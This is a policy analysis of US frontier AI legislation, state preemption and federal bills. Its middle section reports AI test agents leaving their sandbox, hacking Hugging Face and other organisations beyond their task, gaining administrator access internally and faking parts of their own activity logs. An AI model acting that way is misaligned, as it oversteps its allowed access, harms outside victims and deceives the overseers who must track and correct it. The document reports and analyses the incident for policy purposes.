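Two state legislatures passed a ban on dangerous releases when nothing had gone wrong. European legislators never considered some of SB 1047's requirements, such as mandatory shutdowns, and experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. So advocates can get a strict bill through a legislature without an incident. Neither governor accepted the strict text, however, after companies had objected to it.

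An incident doesn't guarantee strict duties either. SB 243 followed a child's death and still lost the duty that companies would probably have found hardest to meet. Kefauver's drug law passed without most of his price rules. A disaster seems to protect only those duties whose connection to it is obvious enough to state in a headline.

The most defensible conclusion is only that a governor can remove a duty with little political risk when the companies that would bear it oppose it and its supporters can't name anyone it would have saved. That fits the ban on dangerous releases in both California and New York, but not the case of recombinant DNA, where the scientists themselves had asked for limits.

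Rules written before any accident, strict or not, can also be loosened later if nothing happens. CSIS suggests that models trained with 10^26 operations might go for months without a serious incident, which could justify raising the threshold to 10^27. The NIH relaxed its DNA rules on similar grounds, but only after laboratories had done years of experiments. A period without reported incidents under the frontier laws would be weaker evidence of safety, because a company can have its model stolen or lose control of an agent without having to report it.

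## What happened when a frontier developer had an incident of its own?

In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California officials concluded that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in. The state later sued OpenAI under more general laws, and members of Congress proposed new laws, but by 5 December 2026 the incident had not led to a binding frontier law.

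### The break-in

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the attack came from its own agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The company had been measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking anyone. OpenAI hadn't told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking for information that would help them score well on the test.

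Hugging Face itself stopped the intrusion, in which it counted more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI later let METR, a research nonprofit, investigate. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Nobody was hurt, and the known financial damage was small.

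The attack tests the attribution explanation because it came from a company's own research rather than a product. If legislators had avoided rules on development only because they couldn't trace harms back to it, the break-in should have changed what they proposed. The break-in also fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than the release of ChatGPT did, because it harmed a particular victim.

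Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their agents had also got into other organizations' systems without permission. Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of three organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had concluded in July only that the law "arguably" didn't require one. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the hack came much closer to meeting some of those definitions than others.

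No public account suggests that the agents copied or changed a frontier model's weights. Even if they had, this would count only if it led to death or injury.

The attack fell far short of the act's thresholds for both casualties and damage. The agents' conduct still closely matched other parts of the act's description of catastrophic risk, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control.

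The state describes the event as a loss of control, but this part of the definition also requires death or bodily injury. According to the state's lawsuit, OpenAI has told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Each of those cases would be reportable under this part only if someone was killed or injured.

**Deception of the developer** is the only part that doesn't require harm. It has three conditions, and the break-in arguably meets at least two.

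The first condition is that the model used deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this was uncertain, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's report in late August supplied much of the missing evidence. METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is hard to call anything but deception.

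The deception must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". "This behavior" means deceiving the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED therefore reads the exemption too broadly when it reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena point out that the test wasn't meant to produce an attack on a real company either.

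The last condition is that the event demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy, since the break-in did little damage and almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk somewhat. But an event can demonstrate increased risk without doing much damage. Hundreds of agents attacked another company, and their developer found out from the victim, which is fairly good evidence that a much worse attack could also go unnoticed until it was too late.

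The fourth part was therefore harder to decide than Snow's remark suggests. He spoke before METR published its findings, and nobody has reported that his office has reconsidered it since.

The state might not have learned much from a report anyway. A report has to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. OpenAI wouldn't have had to explain how long it took to notice the attack or whether there had been earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena also see the definition as circular, because officials often can't tell whether an agent deceived its developer until they have the kind of information that a report is supposed to provide. They would instead require brief reports of unexpected behaviour, dangerous new abilities and security failures, and keep the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures.

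The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is reasonable, and Newsom's working group had warned against flooding officials with trivial reports, but an attack by hundreds of agents on another company isn't trivial. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the thresholds for a report when SB 53 passed. Legislators had apparently set the thresholds above anything AI systems were doing at the time. The agents' attack ten months later was new and serious, but it still didn't meet them.

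The laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition, so they wouldn't have required a report even if they had been in force.

Senator Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong, and later told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He is probably right about reporting, because SB 1047's list of incidents included a critical failure of controls and a model acting on its own, and neither had to involve deception or injury. But the event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have disputed much the same point.

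Whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack is harder to judge. Nathan Calvin, now Encode's general counsel, argues that its audits and its duty to take precautions could have helped. The audits were due to start only in 2026, so a company might not have completed one by July. The duty to take precautions before training seems more relevant, because it would have applied to these models from the start. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047 in 2024, said after the attack that they didn't regret doing so. Khanna still thinks regulation should be federal.

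### OpenAI's request to extend the law

OpenAI asked California on 21 August to amend SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

It proposed two new duties that would apply before a model had any customers. Developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. They would also need stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around the developer's internal controls.

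In September, Lehane (2026) added a third proposal on OpenAI's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. A developer would have to promptly notify another organization in writing if a model under development broke into that organization's systems and materially accessed, altered or destroyed something protected. SB 53 has no such rule. The notice would help organizations that, unlike Hugging Face, don't detect an intrusion themselves.

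The notice would go to the victim, however, not to the state or the public. The proposal also wouldn't cover incidents that stayed inside the company. California alleges that in one case OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems, including the one that stores the company's passwords and keys. Under this proposal, OpenAI wouldn't have had to disclose that. Lehane supports federal reporting of other serious incidents, but OpenAI was still working out which ones a law should cover.

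A company that asks for more regulation may hope to burden its competitors. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said the new duties could create a "moat" around established companies but might also be necessary. OpenAI made a similar argument against state rules in 2025, when it wrote to Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

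The moat argument is weak as long as the duties apply only to large frontier developers. It would become much stronger if California extended them to start-ups. Among the large companies, OpenAI has a simpler reason to want the amendment. It was already strengthening its own security, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a law would make its rivals do the same. (Lehane also writes that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, which is true only of the period since the bill became law.)

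The request left legislators little time to act that year. In even-numbered years, California's legislature can't pass most bills after 31 August, which was ten days after OpenAI's post. No amendment to SB 53 has appeared since. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated", but a new legislature would have to take up the definition of an incident.

### California's lawsuit

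California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances at the top, but doesn't list SB 53 there.

A public nuisance is, roughly, conduct that endangers or seriously disturbs a whole community. Bonta argues that OpenAI created one by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In its unfair competition claim, the state alleges that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it tested models in secure, monitored environments, while it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already got out.

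The state also rejects the popular description of the agents as "rogue". It says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The attribution problem looks much easier here than in the chatbot cases, because the state can point to decisions that people at OpenAI made about where to run a test and how closely to watch it, without having to work out which training text made the agents behave as they did.

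At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users. California's new case concerns testing rather than a deployed product.

#### What the choice of law implies

General law can apply to how AI models are developed once something has gone wrong. Bonta didn't need a new statute, just as the FCC didn't need one for its robocall ruling. Neither of his claims depends on how much computation OpenAI used or how much it earned, so a start-up could face the same suit. He also doesn't have to prove anything about mass casualties.

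The remedies differ from SB 53's too. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, the state wants a court order to stop the harm, the surrender of profits, and fines of $2,500 per violation. SB 53's limit is $1 million per violation, so it would take

$1,000,000 ÷ $2,500 = 400 violations

to reach the same amount. That may not be difficult if the court treats each person OpenAI misled as a separate violation. With 100,000 such people, the maximum would be $250 million. If the court counts only the misleading statements themselves, it could be far less than $1 million.

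The court order could matter more than the fines. A judge might require OpenAI to monitor its agents during every test, which SB 53 lets the company decide in its own framework. But the order would bind only OpenAI, and a judge would write safety rules for a technology that few judges know well. The state also had little basis for a case until an attack happened.

SB 53 may still be useful here despite Bonta's choice. OpenAI could have violated the act's other duties even if it had no incident to report. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow "its own internal policies", but that would violate SB 53 only if the policies were part of the published framework. The Unfair Competition Law also lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other laws, so SB 53 could play a part in the case. Suing over misleading statements was probably easier than arguing about whether an attack with no injuries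 involved catastrophic risk, especially after a state official had said that the attack didn't meet the reporting threshold.

The investigation has already produced information that SB 53's reporting rules might never have produced. OpenAI admitted its losses of control to Bonta's office, which had subpoenaed the company in September. The complaint lists targets besides Hugging Face, including the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. OpenAI has warned dozens of organizations that its agents entered their systems. The state alleges that some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

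#### OpenAI's reply and the status of the case

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. The state disputes that OpenAI cooperated. It says the company answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents.

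Other companies had similar incidents, which makes it more plausible that the problem is hard to solve. Those incidents also made the danger easier to foresee, at least for tests run after the first ones became known. They do not rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

The independent report doesn't settle that claim either. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that took part, agreed at OpenAI's request not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. They looked at 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had acknowledged noticing something irregular in May. The main dispute in the lawsuit is what the company knew and when, and the public still depends on the two parties' accounts of that.

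The case is at an early stage. Bonta wrote in his 22 November newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). No ruling has followed.

### Four proposals in Congress

Members of Congress responded to the break-in with several bills, but the bills' dates and contents show that it didn't inspire all of them.

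| Proposal | Written after the break-in became public? | Main duty | Does it reach development? | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | No, although introduced afterwards | Be able to shut a model down; report incidents | Partly, with an exemption for testing | Introduced 23 July |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Probably | None for most organizations; voluntary standards for agents | No | Announced 3 September |
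| Hawley–Murphy bill | Probably | Liability for hacking by AI agents | Yes, through liability | Introduced by 1 October |
| Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune draft | Unclear; under way by 30 July | Design models to prevent catastrophes | Yes, and it could block releases | No published text by 14 September |

None of the four has become law. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

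#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Their announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), lists the attack on Hugging Face as one of two incidents whose problems the bill addresses. But every page of the bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part.

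The other incident they named, the Commerce Department's June export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, does pass the timing test. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic had to suspend access for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality, and the department lifted the controls later that month. The sponsors complained that the government had "awkwardly" used an export law to shut the models down, and their bill would give it a more suitable power. This proposal responded to a dangerous ability and a clumsy procedure rather than to a harm. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that Moran had introduced a separate bill on incident reporting in June.

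The bill would apply to companies that offer AI systems that use more than $100 million of computing and earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop a system and cut off its users, and would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After such an incident, the department could order a shutdown. A company that defied the order could owe up to $20 million a day.

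The bill's list of incidents is much wider than SB 53's. A model hiding its actions from a monitoring system would count, even if it did no damage. So would unintended conduct that killed 10 people or caused $100 million of economic damage. But an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. The government could argue that the exemption ended when the agents left the controlled environment, and OpenAI could answer that they were still working on the test. The sponsors promoted the bill as an answer to the break-in, but it might not have covered the break-in, probably because they had finished the text before they knew about it.

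#### The agent-security and liability bills

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 3 September. It would give the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for organizations that deploy AI agents. The standards would cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do and a continuous inventory of all the agents an organization runs, according to *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026). They would be voluntary for most organizations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them.

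The break-in probably influenced this bill, but the bill is poorly suited to preventing that kind of harm. Keeping an inventory of its own agents wouldn't have protected Hugging Face from another company's agents. Tamper-proof logs could have helped OpenAI, whose agents falsified their logs, if the company had chosen to follow the standards. Cybersecurity firms such as Palo Alto Networks support the bill, and they also stand to gain business from securing other companies' agents.

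Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed a bill that addresses the harm more directly. It would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Hawley had earlier demanded details of the break-in and called OpenAI's conduct "reckless", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

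This is the best candidate for a harm-driven law that covers AI development, because the event, the timing and the duty all match. It isn't quite a frontier law like SB 53, because liability would give a company a strong reason to contain its agents during tests but would let it decide how. It also specifically targets hacking, so it wouldn't help with a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen.

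#### The Senate negotiations

The strictest proposal comes from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. It would give AI developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) attributes these terms to aides and others close to the talks. The draft would also override state AI laws.

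A researcher's resignation from Anthropic in early September helped draw attention to it. The researcher left with a warning that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that this made some lawmakers take notice, and that Gold's sources considered the senators' draft the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027.

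But the resignation at most helped along a proposal that already existed. Klobuchar had said on 30 July that she and Thune would advance a bill "immediately" after the August recess, according to *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026). Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, relaying a report by Punchbowl, adds that the three senators had nearly reached agreement before a dispute with Anthropic held it up. Anthropic wanted developers to disclose risks publicly, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions.

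The break-in is a more plausible influence, because OpenAI disclosed it nine days before Klobuchar spoke. But nine days is a short time for senators to nearly agree on a new subject, so the talks probably began earlier. The subject isn't a close match either. Cruz described the work as dealing with biological and nuclear threats, and a power to block releases wouldn't have stopped an attack by a model still in testing. The duty of care might have stopped it, depending on its wording.

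The break-in shifted some attention to development, but less than the attribution explanation would predict. Members of Congress could trace this harm to a test at a named company, yet two of their four proposals would do little or nothing about testing. This fits better with Kingdon's idea that people develop solutions before finding problems to attach them to. The Kill Switch Act was ready before its sponsors heard of the attack, and Lehane, writing for OpenAI, described a "closing window" for AI policy.

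### Two California laws on auditors

Newsom signed two California AI bills in September 2026, after the break-in, but both had been introduced in 2025, so the break-in can't have inspired them. SB 813 creates a process for designating independent organizations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 sets up registration for AI auditors and rules on their independence, transparency and accountability.

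The incident may have helped the two bills pass. OpenAI endorsed both on 9 September, after the legislature had passed them, along with bills on children's chatbots and on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Lehane admits that the company hadn't previously endorsed some of the four bills and attributes the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities. The endorsement came too late to change legislators' votes, but it made the bills easier for the governor to sign.

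Both laws bind assessors and auditors, not developers, so neither requires OpenAI to hire anyone or to test a model differently. They could matter more when Illinois's audit duty begins in 2028, or if California adopts one, because companies would then have a better idea of who was qualified to do the audits.

### The European inquiries

The European Union can already investigate under its AI Act, which has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers since August 2026. By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

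Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, far more than SB 53 allows. But some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the AI Act has much the same gap as the proposed Kill Switch Act.

An investigation could also help American officials. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with other countries under an agreement. The Commission might then tell American officials about tests at a San Francisco company.

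### No frontier law yet

Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the most recent state frontier law, ten days before Hugging Face announced the attack. Massachusetts was still considering a bill with independent audits in September. So far the attack has led to a lawsuit, investigations and proposals, but no new obligations for frontier developers in general.

That is weak evidence about what the incident will eventually produce. By early December, less than five months had passed, and California's legislature had been out of session for most of that time. Congress, which already had a drug bill before it, responded to thalidomide in about three months, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law 19 months after the school cases that prompted it.

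## Would federal law keep or replace the state frontier laws?

By 5 December 2026, no federal law had displaced a state frontier law. Congress had rejected a general ban on state AI laws in 2025, and President Trump's executive order against such laws could not cancel them by itself. But two of the main federal frameworks drafted in 2026 would replace most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, while leaving most state laws on chatbots and children in place.

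### Floors, ceilings and bans

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Lawyers use the term preemption both when Congress says explicitly which state laws it is displacing and when a court finds that a state law interferes with a federal one.

A federal law can set a floor or a ceiling for state laws. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so California can require employers to pay more. If it were a ceiling, California's higher minimum wage would be void. Congress can also stop states from regulating something without regulating it itself.

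According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium proposed in 2025 would have broadly kept states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models and systems. Its supporters offered to shorten it from ten years to five, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill.

The moratorium did not distinguish between laws on development and laws on deployment, so it could have blocked SB 243 as well as SB 53. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the moratorium would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing". The lopsided vote against it is therefore poor evidence that senators would refuse to replace the frontier laws with a federal equivalent.

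Supporters of preemption tried repeatedly that autumn to attach it to bills that Congress had to pass, according to the National Education Policy Center's *Tomorrow's Mess*. When those attempts failed, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December.

### What the December order does

An executive order directs federal agencies. This one, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives them several ways to put pressure on states:

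- The Attorney General must set up a task force to sue over state AI laws, for example on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.
- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state AI laws, and states on the list can lose some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

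The order mentions only one state law, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. But the Commerce Department's list must also include laws that may unconstitutionally force AI developers to disclose information. The frontier laws consist largely of disclosure duties, so they are obvious candidates for it. A company could argue on free-speech grounds that SB 53 makes it publish views on a disputed subject. California could answer that the company decides what to promise in its framework.

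Under Section 8 of the order, two White House advisers must recommend a federal law that preempts state AI laws in conflict with the order's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. They may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data centers (apart from general permitting reforms), or state governments' own use of AI. These exceptions cover much of SB 243. They don't include frontier laws such as SB 53, although the advisers could add those under "other topics as shall be determined".

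That difference depends on what a law covers, not on whether harm prompted it. A child-safety law written before any child was harmed would get the same exemption, while SB 243's suicide protocol might lose it for adults. In practice the exemption still favours laws passed after harm, because teenagers' deaths prompted many of the chatbot rules.

The exemption also applies only to what the advisers may recommend to Congress, and nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child-safety law. The Center for American Progress' *President Trump’s AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* criticizes the order for not exempting such laws after the administration had promised to.

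Some of Trump's allies would draw the line elsewhere. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that praises his record on AI, wants a federal framework to treat "child safety and transparency" differently from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". The frontier laws would mostly fall in the first group, because they are mainly transparency laws.

The White House published its recommendations in March 2026. CSIS describes them as a plan for a light-touch national law that would preempt existing and future state AI laws. There is no known federal lawsuit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. This may be partly because the New York and Illinois laws hadn't taken effect by early December, but SB 53 had been in force for eleven months by then.

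### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its frontier chapter borrows heavily from the state laws. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and incident reports would be due within 15 days, as in California.

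The draft also goes further than the states in some ways. An event could count as a critical safety incident without any injury or damage, although deception of the developer would no longer count. Every six months, a large developer would need a review by a licensed "independent verification organization", which would judge whether the company was doing enough about catastrophic risk. Illinois's audit does not cover that question. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests models, would license the verifiers. Federal and state attorneys general could seek up to $1 million per violation per day.

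In exchange, states would be unable for three years to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said that the three frontier laws would be "federalized". The draft gives that word no separate meaning. California would also lose its law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

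Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thinks its preemption makes it harmful on balance. The draft defines development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. Nobody can be sure how broadly courts would read the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", because no existing preemption law uses it.

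The draft would probably have let states respond to Sewell Setzer's death by making chatbot companies refer suicidal users to a crisis line, because such a law concerns a service already on offer. It would probably have blocked a law making developers train their models to recognise a suicidal teenager, because that regulates development. No state had yet responded to a harm with a law of this kind.

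### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier chapter into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. They introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action beyond its referral to two committees.

OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in two days earlier. Congressman Jay Obernolte's announcement includes a statement about an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week". The break-in gave the sponsors a good example, but most of the bill's approach, including the wider definition of an incident, was already in the June draft.

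The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, without SB 53's condition that someone die or be injured. Under the bill, the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI acknowledged to California would arguably have been reportable, as would a theft of model weights that hurt nobody. The bill also restores deception of the developer to the list of incidents.

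#### Who is covered, and what a violation costs

The bill sets its higher tiers by spending as well as revenue. A developer is "large" if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" if it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

A start-up that has spent $2 billion on models and earned $60 million would be large under this bill but not under SB 53. That closes much of SB 53's gap for companies that build powerful models before they have many customers. Conversely, a company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent only $800 million on AI over three years would escape the stricter duties.

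Every frontier developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred, and even the smallest could owe a penalty. If a company waited 20 days, it would be 17 days late:

17 days × $1 million = $17 million

The three state laws together would allow at most $7 million for the same delay, even if it was a repeat violation.

#### Minimum standards and outside checks

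A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. This addresses the main complaint about SB 53, that a company can comply by promising very little. Bullock cites xAI's framework as one that meets California's requirements in only cursory, general terms.

The bill would require large developers to have a yearly compliance audit, in wording close to Illinois's. Very large developers would also need a licensed verifier to report at least every six months on whether they had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as safeguards good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

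This test could be rather easy to pass. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage:

0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million

If the company expects $5 billion of benefits from the model, the benefits outweigh the risk by 50 to 1. The bill doesn't explain how to compare deaths with economic benefits, or whether it matters that the people at risk may not be the ones who benefit. The Under Secretary could settle some of this through rules for the verifiers.

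A verifier that finds a serious weakness can recommend changes, and the company then has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do. The bill's penalties cover a company that refuses access or fails to respond, but they don't clearly cover one that responds on time and leaves the weakness in place. Bullock had raised the same problem with the June draft.

#### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

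None of the state acts gives officials a power like this. The power is narrower than SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases, because the government would first have to learn of the danger and then prove it was imminent.

The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on that ground. That should discourage improvised measures such as the June export controls on Anthropic's models, if the government justified those controls on the same ground.

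#### What the states would lose

Section 9 of the bill bars states from adopting or enforcing rules that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for public disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting, but only where the rules concern catastrophic risk or AI safety incidents. The sponsors' summary, Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets. That summary and the ban on enforcing existing rules both make it hard for California to argue convincingly that SB 53's duties aren't "new".

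This is much narrower than the June draft, but it has no expiry date. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that deploy AI and apply their general laws to AI developers. California's suit against OpenAI rests on such laws, so a similar suit should still be possible. State whistleblower protections would probably survive, because the clause deals with what developers disclose, not what their employees do. State attorneys general who opted in would receive reports and could enforce the federal duties, but a federal suit over the same violations would put their own suits on hold.

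Section 9 doesn't obviously cover a state ban on dangerous releases, because such a ban isn't a disclosure, audit or reporting rule. A company would argue that the ban conflicts with the federal system of emergency orders, and it might win. As worded, though, the bill would remove the mild duties that states have enacted and could leave room for the strict ban that two governors rejected.

The other problem is that preemption would start as soon as the bill became law, but developers would not need a federal framework for a year, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. California's framework duty could lapse a year before its replacement began. Adding a sentence to delay section 9 would fix this.

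### The SAFE AI Act and Anthropic's draft

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it would bring in outside reviewers and leave room for states to set their own safeguards.

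Jacobs also complained about models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The outline clearly came after those events, so unlike the FRONTIER Act, it could have drawn on them. But most of its duties were already familiar from the state laws.

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill privately in Congress until Politico published the text on 16 October. The bill would override some state laws, but the company admitted that its wording on this point was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The Next Web reported that, under the bill, evaluators would not need a license and the government would have to convince a court of an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act first and a court would review the order later. Safety advocates thought Anthropic's bill was too weak.

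| Proposal | Main duties | Who enforces them | Could states go further? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft, June) | Frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, licensed verifiers every six months | CAISI; federal and state attorneys general | Not on development, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Frameworks that meet federal minimums, reports within 72 hours, audits, emergency orders | Commerce Department; US attorney general; state attorneys general who opt in | Not on disclosure, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk |
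| Anthropic's text (October) | Outside evaluation by unlicensed evaluators | A court would have to agree to block a model | Not in some areas, under wording that Anthropic promised to change |
| SAFE AI Act (outline, November) | Frameworks, incident reports, outside review, emergency power | Not specified in the announcement | Yes |

### The arguments for one national rule

The most common argument for preemption is that a patchwork of state laws would be burdensome. In his order, Trump warns that 50 different regimes would be especially hard on start-ups. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework helps consumers and industry only if it is a single, preemptive statute.

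This argument is sound for AI laws in general but weak for the three frontier laws, which are nearly identical and bind hardly any start-ups. State rules on chatbots, hiring software and deepfakes vary much more and affect many more businesses. The FRONTIER Act would leave most of those rules in place, so it preempts the wrong laws if its aim is to save companies money.

Bullock's argument about competence is better. A federal agency can hire specialists, work with intelligence services and write detailed rules, and building one that does this well takes years. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency clear power to set standards for them, so Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by being lenient. The Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI.

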